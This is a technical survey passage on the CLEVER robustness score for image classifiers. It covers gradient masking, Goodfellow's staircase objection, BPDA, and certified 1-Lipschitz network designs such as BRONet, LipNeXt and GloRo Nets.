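Weng and colleagues made this comparison on eleven networks. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used a network with one hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two defended versions of that convolutional network. One version used defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the class probabilities produced by an earlier network. The other used bounded ReLU, which caps each unit's output at a fixed maximum. The remaining three networks were the ImageNet classifiers.

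They used 500 test images for each small network and 100 for each ImageNet classifier, and skipped misclassified images. For each image they chose three target classes: the least likely class, a random one and the runner-up. The main attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, was among the strongest at the time and succeeded on every image. The table gives average $\ell_2$ distances, with scores above the attack's average in bold.

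| Network | Attack, least likely | CLEVER | Attack, random | CLEVER | Attack, runner-up | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 2.575 | 1.409 | 1.833 | 1.432 | 1.128 | **1.383** |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.377 | 1.257 | 2.005 | 1.227 | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| MNIST, distilled | 2.644 | 1.532 | 2.240 | 1.340 | 1.542 | 1.330 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 2.349 | **3.312** | 1.923 | **2.565** | 1.404 | **1.583** |
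| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 1.123 | 0.620 | 0.673 | 0.597 | 0.262 | **0.599** |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.836 | 0.156 | 0.372 | 0.146 | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 2.065 | 0.347 | 0.624 | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.220 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.407 | 0.140 | 0.303 | 0.103 | 0.152 | 0.052 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.628 | 0.524 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.767 | 0.357 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
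| MobileNet | 0.837 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.190 | 0.144 |

In five of the 33 comparisons, the average score is higher than the average attack distance. Both averages cover the same images, so in each case at least one image has a score that is provably too high. For the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score against the runner-up is 2.3 times the average attack distance.

The score can also be an overestimate for individual images even when the average score is below the attack distance. Weng and colleagues counted these overestimates for the ImageNet classifiers. For Inception-v3, the score exceeded the distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack on 25% of images when the target was the least likely class, 23% when it was a random class and 15% when it was the runner-up. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, the share was at most 4%.

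These percentages are minimums because they count only the errors that this attack exposed. A simpler attack, the iterative fast gradient sign method, found much larger $\ell_2$ perturbations, and no Inception-v3 score was too high when compared with those. The scores were the same in both comparisons, so the fall from 25% to 0% came entirely from using a weaker attack.

In the $\ell_\infty$ comparison on these classifiers, neither attack exposed any errors. The average scores were between 0.001 and 0.003, while the attack distances were between 0.006 and 0.031. Weng and colleagues also computed scores covering every rival class for the eight small networks, and the averages were all below the attack distances. For the undefended convolutional MNIST network, the average $\ell_2$ score was 0.72, compared with 1.50 for the attack.

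Weng and colleagues acknowledged the Inception-v3 errors but noted that the scores exceeded the attack distances by fairly small amounts. They took the small gaps on most images as a sign that the attack was close to optimal. They also proposed using the score as a "security checkpoint", where a large gap would suggest that a stronger attack exists. Both interpretations depend on the score being a lower bound on the minimum. If the score can be too high, a small gap may mean only that the score and the attack distance overestimate the minimum by similar amounts.

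The score can also mislead when used only for ranking. On MNIST, bounded ReLU raised the average score for the least likely class from 1.257 to 3.312, and Weng and colleagues concluded that the defense made the network more resilient. Yet the attack distance fell slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349, as it did for the other two types of target. A plausible explanation is that a unit at its cap has zero slope, so the gradient may be small in much of the sampled ball even if the margin falls steeply near the image.

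The same network also had the lowest share of images that passed the goodness-of-fit test, and it was the main exception to the finding that fewer batches barely change the scores. Weng and colleagues recommend starting with a small number of batches and doubling it until the scores settle. This would catch a network whose scores are still changing, but it would miss a steep region so small that no batch includes a point from it.

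### A second-order version

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, derived a related score that uses the exact gradient at the input. It requires a network whose margin is twice differentiable, such as one with tanh activations. Let $\gamma$ be the margin at $x$, $b$ the $\ell_2$ norm of its gradient at $x$, and $a$ the largest norm of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, anywhere in the ball. A Taylor expansion gives

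$$g_j(x + \delta) \ge \gamma - b\,\|\delta\|_2 - \tfrac12 a\,\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

Solving for the distance at which the right side reaches zero gives the radius

$$\min\left\{\frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\gamma}}{a},\; R\right\}.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, $b = 1$ and $a = 2$, the radius is 1. This is a certificate if $a$ is a proven upper bound. The second-order score instead estimates $a$ from sampled Hessians and a reverse Weibull fit, so it can underestimate $a$, just as the original score can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. It also computes each Hessian's norm by power iteration, which can make the estimate too low as well.

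Weng and colleagues compared the two scores on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10, using 100 batches of 200 points. Against the runner-up class, the second-order score was larger for 82% of images, with an average of 0.026 compared with 0.024. Against a random class, it was larger for only 24%, with an average of 0.036 compared with 0.049. Both scores were well below the average distortion Carlini and Wagner's attack needed, which was 0.101 for the runner-up class and 0.264 for a random class.

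The method does not work for ReLU networks because their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks. Every sampled Hessian would be zero, and the formula would reduce to the margin divided by the gradient at $x$, which does not account for any change of slope in the ball. The same paper adapts CLEVER to networks with non-differentiable input transformations.

### How researchers use the score in 2025 and 2026

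Provable local bounds, such as those of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, have improved since 2018. But sampling works on any network whose gradients are available, and researchers still use CLEVER to compare models.

Some papers that use CLEVER take far fewer samples than the original experiments. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) proposes a new robustness measure and compares it with several metrics, including CLEVER. It studies models including a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. For CLEVER, it draws 100 points per input from an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.1 and takes the largest gradient norm. The smaller ball keeps the samples closer to the input, but with only 100 points, a steep region must fill about 3% of the ball to have a 95% chance of being sampled. CLEVER also caps its score at the ball's radius, so no score can exceed 0.1.

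Others use the name CLEVER for what seems to be a different quantity. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) introduces CLEVER as an approximation of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, but then reports an average distance for each class as the score. It interprets a low value as a sign that the class's samples cluster tightly in feature space. The original score depends on a margin and its gradients and does not measure clustering.

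Summaries of earlier work can also blur the distinction between an estimate and a bound. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) lists CLEVER as its first example of work that computes tighter upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant. The next sentence correctly describes CLEVER as an estimate from random gradients, but a reader could easily mistake the score for a certificate.

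## How gradient masking makes the estimated radius too large

CLEVER can overestimate robustness when its samples miss the steep parts of a margin, or when the samples are well placed but the gradients there do not reflect how the network's output changes. Attacks follow the same gradients, and researchers who study attacks had already named this problem gradient masking.

### Masking hides adversarial perturbations without removing them

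Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defenses that produce a model without useful gradients. One example is a nearest neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest stored example. Its output is constant except where it jumps from one label to another, so its gradient is zero wherever a gradient exists. The gradient therefore doesn't show an attacker how to change the input, but a small change to an input near a jump can still cause a misclassification.

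Masking therefore makes attacks find larger perturbations, while the minimum adversarial perturbation can stay the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly notes that masking may make an attack fail without shrinking the set of adversarial perturbations.

Papernot and colleagues used a substitute network to separate gradient masking from real robustness. They trained it to imitate the target's labels, computed perturbations from its gradients, and applied them to the target. One target had been trained on adversarial perturbations of up to 0.15 per pixel. Perturbations of size 0.3 fooled it 10% of the time when they came from its own gradients and 39% of the time when they came from the substitute's. The attacker with less information did better, so the target's own gradients were misleading. When the training perturbations had size 0.3, the rates were 0.9% and 1.3%,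 which suggests real robustness at that size. But these were one-step attacks, and stronger ones might have succeeded more often.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied masking that follows directly from a defense's design. They called it obfuscated gradients and found three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Rounding pixel values is an example.
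- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomize the input or the network. The gradient for one random draw can differ greatly from the average.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defenses that run many network evaluations in a row, which multiplies many slopes together.

These kinds of masking affect CLEVER differently because the score depends on the gradient's size, not its direction. The danger is gradients that are too small, since vanishing or zero gradients lower the estimated Lipschitz constant and so raise the score. Exploding gradients lower the score. Random draws also tend to lower it, because the norm of an average gradient is never larger than the average of the norms.

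Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference whose robustness against attackers with full access to the network had been claimed but not proved. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially. The table shows the accuracy of four of the seven under the defenders' own attacks and under the new ones.

| Defense | Kind of masking | Accuracy, defenders' attacks | Accuracy, new attacks |
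|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations such as image quilting | shattered, some also stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that records which thresholds the value exceeds. Ian Goodfellow, who later raised the objection to CLEVER, was one of its inventors. A network that combined the encoding with training on adversarial perturbations kept 80% accuracy under the inventors' own attack, but only 30% under the new attack. A network trained the same way without the encoding kept 47%.

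There had been a warning in the designers' own results. Perturbations computed on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the attack that had full access. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five signs of masking:

1. One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps, which suggests that the longer search gets stuck.
2. Attacks without access to gradients succeed more often than attacks with access.
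3. An attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some inputs.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial perturbations where gradient-based attacks find none.
5. Allowing larger perturbations does not make the attack succeed more often.

They caution that these signs may not reveal every case.

### Masking in recent evaluations

The problem persists in defenses newer than those from 2018. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier that adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. Under a standard suite of attacks, the classifier kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The rule for combining predictions masked the gradients, so the researchers computed perturbations on a copy that used a simple average instead. They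 also averaged gradients over many random draws and ran the attack for more steps. Accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

Attacks also need checking. An error in the first version of their evaluation allowed perturbations ten times larger than the stated limit, and the published figures come from a corrected version.

Masking can also arise without a defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary image classifiers to recognize whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Against one of them, a ResNet-20, a standard attack failed on every image, even when it could change each pixel to any value.

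The cause was rounding in the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. For one image, the two class scores were about 49.2 and −48.6. The exact probability of the wrong class is about $10^{-42}$, but the computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, so it was zero. Backpropagation multiplies by this gradient, so the gradient with respect to every pixel was also zero.

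Mahmood and colleagues then attacked the difference between the two scores directly. Accuracy was still 99.5% for perturbations of up to 16/255, but it was 50% at 64/255 and 0% with unlimited changes. This network seems to have been robust to small perturbations, while its apparent robustness to large ones came from masking.

Two papers from 2026 report similar problems in other settings. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* warns that heavily quantized networks, which store values in very few bits, look resistant to simple gradient attacks because the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Attackers can get around this by computing perturbations on a full-precision copy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* finds the same mistake in research on model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model. Researchers there test defenses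 that alter the gradients attacks depend on, but the attacks they use do not adapt to the defenses.

Researchers now routinely check for some of the 2018 warning signs. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) verifies that attacks on its defense improve with more steps, and that a gradient-free attack does worse than gradient-based ones. But *Auto-ART* (2026) still describes masking as a recurring pitfall, with no single procedure that covers deterministic, randomized, multimodal and agent-based systems.

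### Goodfellow's staircase

The objection that Goodfellow raised in 2018 was that CLEVER inherits this weakness from attacks. His argument has six steps.

1. Take a network $g$ with a large local Lipschitz constant, such as an ordinary undefended classifier.
2. Put a staircase function in front of it, $h(x) = \lceil cx \rceil / c$, which rounds each input coordinate up to the next multiple of $1/c$. The new network is $f(x) = g(h(x))$.
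3. The staircase is flat except at its jumps, which have zero total volume. With probability 1, every sampled gradient of $f$ is therefore zero. CLEVER treats $f$ as constant and rates it as highly robust.
4. A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is intended only for functions that have one. To satisfy this condition, replace each jump with a steep linear ramp of width $\delta$. For any fixed number of samples, narrow enough ramps make the probability of seeing a nonzero gradient as small as one likes.
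5. Computers round every number to finitely many bits, so any function they compute either is constant or changes in jumps. Rounding can also turn a small gradient into exactly zero.
6. CLEVER gives no warning when any of this happens. A user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

With $c = 255$, the staircase leaves an ordinary 8-bit image unchanged, because its pixel values are already multiples of 1/255. The networks $f$ and $g$ therefore give identical predictions on every such image, so any adversarial 8-bit image works equally well against both.

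### The staircase in one dimension

Suppose a network has one input and the margin $g(x) = 20(0.6 - x)$. At $x = 0.5$ the margin is 2, the Lipschitz constant is 20, and the certified radius is $2/20 = 0.1$, which is the exact distance to the boundary at 0.6.

A staircase with 255 steps per unit rounds 0.5 up to $128/255$, or about 0.502, so the margin becomes 1.96. As $x$ increases, the margin falls by 0.078 at each jump. It reaches zero just after $x = 152/255$, at a distance of 0.096, and becomes negative just after $x = 0.6$. The minimum adversarial perturbation is therefore about 0.096 or 0.1, depending on which class wins a tie.

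CLEVER measures a gradient of zero at every sample, so its estimated Lipschitz constant is zero and the quotient is infinite. The score is therefore capped at $R$, the radius of the sampled ball. With the original setting of $R = 5$, the capped score is still about 50 times the true distance.

If ramps that fill a share $q$ of each step replace the jumps, each ramp has to rise by a full step within that share, so its slope is $1/q$ and the Lipschitz constant of the margin is $20/q$. The table shows the effect of narrowing the ramps. Its last column gives the probability that 512,000 uniform samples all miss the ramps.

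| Share of each step, $q$ | True distance | Lipschitz constant | Certified radius | Probability of missing every ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no staircase) | 0.100 | 20 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 0.097 | 100 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.096 | 20,000 | 0.0001 | practically 0 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.096 | 20 million | $10^{-7}$ | 60% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.096 | 2 billion | $10^{-9}$ | 99.5% |

The true distance barely changes, but the certified radius from the exact Lipschitz constant falls towards zero. A sound upper bound on the constant could only give a smaller radius, which would be valid but too small to be useful for this network.

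The CLEVER score, by contrast, depends on whether any sample lands on a ramp. If at least one does, the measured gradient is $20/q$. The endpoint of the fitted distribution cannot be below the largest observation, so the score is at most the certified radius in the table. If every sample misses, the score is 5. At $q = 10^{-6}$, two runs on the same network could give scores that differ by a factor of 50 million.

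### The staircase in 784 dimensions

On an MNIST image, the staircase applies to each of the 784 pixels. A sampled point has a nonzero gradient if any pixel that affects the margin lies on a ramp, so any of hundreds of pixels can reveal the staircase in a single sample.

A random point in a ball of radius 5 typically differs from the center by about 0.18 in each pixel, or roughly 45 steps. Its position within a step is therefore almost uniform. In total, 512,000 samples contain

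$$512{,}000 \times 784 \approx 401 \text{ million}$$

pixel values, each of which has a probability $q$ of landing on a ramp. If every pixel matters, the expected number of hits falls below one only when $q$ is less than about 2.5 billionths. Even then the samples miss every ramp only 37% of the time. To miss all of them with 95% probability, $q$ must be about 0.13 billionths.

Ramps wide enough for samples to land on do not raise the CLEVER score. If a linear margin gives every pixel equal weight, each pixel's component of the gradient is 1/28 of the gradient's $\ell_2$ norm, because $\sqrt{784} = 28$. A ramp multiplies that component by $1/q$, so when $q$ is below 1/28, landing on a single ramp produces a gradient larger than the original. With wider ramps, many pixels lie on ramps at once, and the measured gradient is again larger. In both cases CLEVER underestimates the radius, which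 is the safe direction.

The ramps that would make CLEVER's estimate too large are too narrow for the single-precision arithmetic that most networks use. At $q = 2.5 \times 10^{-9}$, a ramp is about $10^{-11}$ wide. Single-precision numbers have 23 bits after the leading 1, as Mahmood and colleagues describe, so neighboring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, some 6,000 times the width of a ramp. Almost every ramp would fall between two representable numbers, so the program would compute a step function instead.

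Goodfellow's fourth step is still mathematically correct, and tens of thousands of double-precision numbers would fit on each ramp. For a single-precision image classifier, however, ramps add no practical danger beyond that of actual jumps and rounding.

### When rounding removes the gradient

Rounding a function's values does not by itself distort CLEVER's estimate. A computer can evaluate $20(0.6 - x)$ only to limited precision, so the computed values change in tiny jumps. Backpropagation still returns a slope of −20 everywhere, because it applies the rules of calculus to the formula instead of measuring those jumps. Goodfellow's observation that computed functions are not Lipschitz continuous is therefore a valid objection to applying the theorem literally, but a weak reason to expect bad scores.

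Rounding inside backpropagation is more serious. If a sigmoid unit outputs $s$, its slope is $s(1 - s)$. For an input of 18, the exact slope is about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, but in single precision $s$ rounds to 1, so the computed slope is exactly 0.

Goodfellow cited an experiment in which such zeros had already misled an evaluation. In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained small networks with a penalty that pushed their hidden units into saturation, where sigmoid outputs are close to 0 or 1. Under a one-step gradient attack, the saturated sigmoid network was 96.6% accurate, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary one. For 97.9% of the images, every coordinate of the computed gradient was exactly zero, so the attack did not change those images.

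Brendel and Bethge then made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient, and applied the resulting perturbations to the original network. Its accuracy fell to 1.7%, which showed that it was as fragile as the ordinary network.

More precise arithmetic would help this attack more than it would help CLEVER. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one if its signs are correct. CLEVER divides by the gradient's size, so its score would still reach the cap if the gradient at every sample were accurately computed as $10^{-10}$.

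### Logits and random samples

Weng and colleagues replied later in 2018, in the paper that introduced the second-order score. They wrote that BPDA, an attack technique from Athalye and colleagues, allowed the concerns to be "safely eliminated", and gave three other reasons why CLEVER avoids masking.

CLEVER uses the logits, the class scores before the softmax, which works well against masking in the softmax. On the ballot classifiers, the difference between logits still had a useful gradient where the loss had none. Using the logits also defeats defensive distillation, which hides gradients by saturating the softmax. It would probably also have worked on Brendel and Bethge's ReLU network, where they found that the softmax had saturated.

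But it does not follow from this that CLEVER is not subject to saturated sigmoid units, as Weng and colleagues concluded. Goodfellow's example concerned sigmoid units inside the network. Using logits skips only the last step, and backpropagation from a logit still passes through every hidden unit. In Brendel and Bethge's sigmoid network, the hidden units were saturated, and the successful attack had to change their slopes. Neither side tested CLEVER on such a network.

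Weng and colleagues also argue that CLEVER is likely to reach points outside masked regions because it samples many random points around the image. This helps against defenses that flatten the network only close to each image, but not against a staircase, which is flat around almost every point in the ball. In high dimensions, samples that fall outside a flat region near the image also miss any steep region there.

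### Was it a black-box objection?

The reply also describes CLEVER as a white-box tool, meant for designers who know how their network processes its input. It says Goodfellow's concern applies to the black-box setting, where an evaluator sees only outputs and has to estimate gradients from the changes in output between nearby inputs (finite differences).

The staircase argument does not depend on that setting, because the true derivative of $f$ is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation through the rounding step also returns zero, even for a user who knows the network's code. Goodfellow had also written that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knew what was removing the gradient and could correct for it, for example by taking out the staircase.

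Finite differences can work better than backpropagation here. In the one-dimensional example, the margin is 1.96 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.94 at $x = 0.55$. Dividing the change by 0.05 gives a slope of about 20.4, close to the original network's 20. A slope estimated over a much shorter distance would usually be zero, or enormous if the interval crossed a jump. An evaluator without access to the network's internals could therefore detect a sensitivity that the exact gradient does not show, which is the second of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs.

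The white-box point is a better answer to the rounding part of the objection, because backpropagation ignores the small jumps in computed values. But Weng and colleagues add the condition "unless backpropagation fails", and it does fail on saturated units.

White-box access lets an evaluator look for the step that masks the gradient and replace it. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how well the replacement works.

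### Replacing the masked step with BPDA

Athalye and colleagues designed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation for attacks on shattered gradients. The attack runs the real network forward, including the non-differentiable step $h$. When it computes the gradient, it uses a smooth stand-in for $h$. If $h(x)$ is close to $x$, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose slope is 1:

$$\nabla_x\, g(h(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla g \text{ evaluated at } h(x).$$

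Other steps need different stand-ins. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual rise. They found it important to use the stand-in only on the backward pass, because using it on the forward pass as well made some attacks much less effective and others completely ineffective.

Weng and colleagues use the identity version in CLEVER. They sample a point $x$ in the ball, compute $h(x)$, and record the gradient norm of $g$ at $h(x)$. In the one-dimensional example with 255 steps, every recorded gradient has size 20, so the score is $1.96/20 = 0.098$. This is close to the true distance and much better than 5.

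They then tested the method on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, and two transformations that mask gradients. Bit-depth reduction kept the three highest bits of each 8-bit color value and set the rest to zero. JPEG compression used a quality setting of 75%. They drew 200 batches of 1,024 points for each of 100 images, excluding any that were misclassified. The table gives average $\ell_2$ scores and the average distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed.

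| Target class | Attack | CLEVER, no transformation | CLEVER with BPDA, bit-depth reduction | CLEVER with BPDA, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.206 | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.528 | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.661 | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

Weng and colleagues saw no increase in the scores after the transformations, and concluded that the transformations do not make the model intrinsically more robust. The scores fell by 19% to 28%, possibly because the classifier is less confident about degraded images, which would shrink the margins.

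The experiment shows that BPDA prevents CLEVER from producing a huge radius for these two transformations. It does not test Goodfellow's prediction, because the paper reports no scores for the transformed networks without BPDA. For bit-depth reduction, it follows mathematically that without BPDA every gradient would be zero and every score would equal the cap. The experiment also does not show that the BPDA scores are lower bounds, because the paper gives only one attack distance for each target class, with no separate distances for the two transformed networks.

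### The score describes the network without its first step

With the identity as a stand-in, the transformation affects where CLEVER measures the gradient and how large the margin is, but the calculation leaves out the transformation's own slopes. The score therefore estimates the distance from the transformed image $h(x)$ to the boundary of $g$, while users want the distance from $x$ to the boundary of $g(h(x))$, the network they deploy.

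These distances can differ a lot when the steps are coarse. For example, with the same margin, $20(0.6 - x)$, but only three bits, $h$ rounds down to a multiple of 1/8. The input 0.62 becomes 0.5, which gives a margin of 2 and a score of $2/20 = 0.1$. At $x = 0.625$, the rounded value jumps to 0.625 and the margin becomes −0.5. The true distance is therefore 0.005, so the score is 20 times too large, even though CLEVER used the exact Lipschitz constant of $g$.

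In one dimension, this error cannot exceed the width of one step. With 255 steps per unit, that width is 0.004, which is negligible. With three-bit color, it is about 0.125, more than the average runner-up score of 0.102 for DenseNet-121. The example does not prove that those scores were too high. However, using the identity as a stand-in for $h$ is justified by $h(x)$ being close to $x$, and that approximation is much less accurate for three-bit color than for Goodfellow's staircase.

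The score can also miss real robustness that a transformation adds. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked ImageNet classifiers that first compress and reconstruct the image. Under perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, a ResNet-50 kept 0.24% accuracy with JPEG and about 21% with two learned compression methods that produce realistic reconstructions. Räber and colleagues argue that masking does not explain the difference, because attacks designed to get around masking did not remove it. Most of their attacks ran for only ten steps, so longer ones might succeed more often. Even if the gain is real, a CLEVER score that treats the compressor as the identity does not account for the adversarial noise it removes.

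The most effective attacks in those experiments used the compressor's own gradients, or those of a separate network trained to imitate it, rather than the identity as a stand-in.

A poor stand-in also does more harm in CLEVER than in an attack. An attack ends by running the real network on the perturbed image. If the prediction changes, the perturbation is adversarial, even if the gradients used to find it were inaccurate. CLEVER has no such check, and the size of the stand-in's slope directly affects the denominator of its score. For the saturated sigmoid network, an attacker can try several reduced slopes and keep whichever works. In CLEVER, each slope would give a different score, and the method provides no way to tell which score is right.

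### Failure without warning

BPDA helps only if the user knows which operation masks the gradient. This is easy to identify when it is a separate transformation such as JPEG compression, but harder when it is a rule for combining layers, as in the ensemble defense, or rounding in a network that nobody meant to protect. The reply gives no way to detect these harder cases, so it leaves Goodfellow's sixth step unanswered.

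The failure is easy to notice when a staircase makes every sampled gradient exactly zero and every score equal to the cap. Partial masking is harder to notice because the gradients are small but not zero, and the score looks plausible.

Another way to check CLEVER's estimate of the Lipschitz constant is to compute slopes between pairs of points. If any slope exceeds the estimate, the estimate is too low. On the one-dimensional staircase, the slope between 0.5 and 0.55 is 20.4, so an estimate of zero must be wrong. In 784 dimensions, random pairs rarely come close to the steepest slope, but an image and an adversarial version of it can give a much steeper one.

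The score is still an estimate, not a certificate, even if it passes this check or is computed with BPDA, which can correct the sampled gradients.

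## Networks trained with a known constant, and errors in their certifiers

A designer can fix a network's Lipschitz constant before training instead of bounding it afterward. If no layer enlarges a change in its input, the whole network has a constant of at most 1. For such a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is the gap between the top two class scores divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so certifying an input takes a single run of the network. The guarantee depends on every layer having a constant of at most 1, and some certifiers have computed these constants incorrectly.

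### Three ways to build the layers

A weight matrix satisfies the constraint if its norm is at most 1, but most methods are designed to make the matrix orthogonal, so that it preserves the length of every vector. A layer that only avoids stretching may shrink some directions, and the shrinkage compounds across layers. If each of 32 layers shrinks a direction by 10%, only about 3% of a change along it reaches the output. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether they impose the constraint through the loss, the layer or the optimizer.

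The first route adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when $W$ is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on the penalty alone turns each singular value $\sigma$ into $\sigma(3 - \sigma^2)/2$, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. But training also follows the classification loss, which pulls the matrix away again, so the result is only nearly orthogonal. If each of 32 layers has a norm of 1.01, the network's constant could be as high as 1.37. A certifier therefore still has to bound the norms after training.

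The second route computes $W$ from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing*, used

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

The matrix $W$ flips the sign of the part of the input in the span of $V$'s columns and leaves the rest unchanged. If $V$ is the single column $(1, 1)$, $W$ maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(-x_2, -x_1)$, which has the same length. $V$ must have fewer columns than rows, because an invertible square $V$ always gives $W = -I$ and training could not change the layer. A Fourier transform turns a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and the formula applies to each of those matrices. The resulting network is called BRONet.

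Some other formulas of this kind produce layers that are only approximately orthogonal in practice. Lai and colleagues point to SOC, which cuts off an infinite series, and LOT, which finds a matrix square root by Newton's method. When they started LOT from a common random initialization, it produced a layer that was not orthogonal, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

The third route starts with an orthogonal matrix and designs the optimizer so that every update keeps it orthogonal:

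$$W \leftarrow W\exp(-\eta A), \qquad A = \tfrac12\left(W^\top G - G^\top W\right).$$

Here $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Transposing $A$ changes its sign, so its exponential is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, the exponential is a rotation.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, made this approach fast enough for networks with billions of parameters. Matrix exponentials are slow to compute, but the updates of a large network are small, so the first few terms of the series are usually enough. For the smallest updates they use $I + B + B^2/2$, where $B = -\eta A$. For a rotation by a small angle $a$, this approximation stretches vectors by a factor of about $1 + a^4/8$, an excess of at most two parts in ten million for these updates. The errors accumulate because the approximation only stretches vectors and never shrinks them.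 LipNeXt therefore resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution only shifts the image, and flips its sign if the entry is $-1$. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its features by one position and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged.

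### An extra class for inputs that cannot be certified

A network can be 1-Lipschitz and still have certified radii close to zero if its margins are small, so training must also enlarge the margins. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, did this with an extra class, written $\bot$, which means "not certified". Their networks, called GloRo Nets, are not 1-Lipschitz. The method computes a product bound on each margin's constant during training and uses it to calculate the score of the extra class:

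$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{j \ne c}\{f_j(x) + \varepsilon L_j\}.$$

The score $f_\bot(x)$ is the highest that any rival class could reach within a distance $\varepsilon$ if the predicted class's score stayed fixed and the margin shrank as fast as its Lipschitz constant allows. If the predicted class scores higher than $f_\bot(x)$, the margin theorem certifies the prediction at radius $\varepsilon$.

In the earlier three-class example, the scores of A, B and C are 7, 4 and 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the score of $\bot$ is the larger of $4 + 1.6$ and $1 + 4.8$, which is 5.8. This is below A's score of 7, so the network certifies the prediction. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the score of $\bot$ is $1 + 7.2 = 8.2$, which is above 7, so the network outputs $\bot$ instead of A.

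Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss and treats $\bot$ as a class that is never correct. In the example, the softmax probability of A is 0.95 without the extra class. With it, the probability is 0.74 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and 0.23 at $\varepsilon = 0.6$. The optimizer can raise this probability by widening the margins or lowering the Lipschitz constants, so the loss also discourages unnecessary steepness.

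On CIFAR-10, a GloRo network had 77.0% accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255. Its product bound was 15.8, and an optimizer searching for the steepest slope found a slope of 11.0, so the bound was at most about 1.4 times too large. This fits Kuang and colleagues' argument that the product bound can be reasonably tight if training keeps it small. Certifying all 10,000 test images took 0.4 seconds.

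Lai and colleagues later introduced a "logit annealing" loss, which gives less weight to images whose margins are already large, so that training concentrates on images with smaller margins. It raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 36.4% to 37.6% at radius 36/255, and from 17.5% to 19.6% at radius 108/255.

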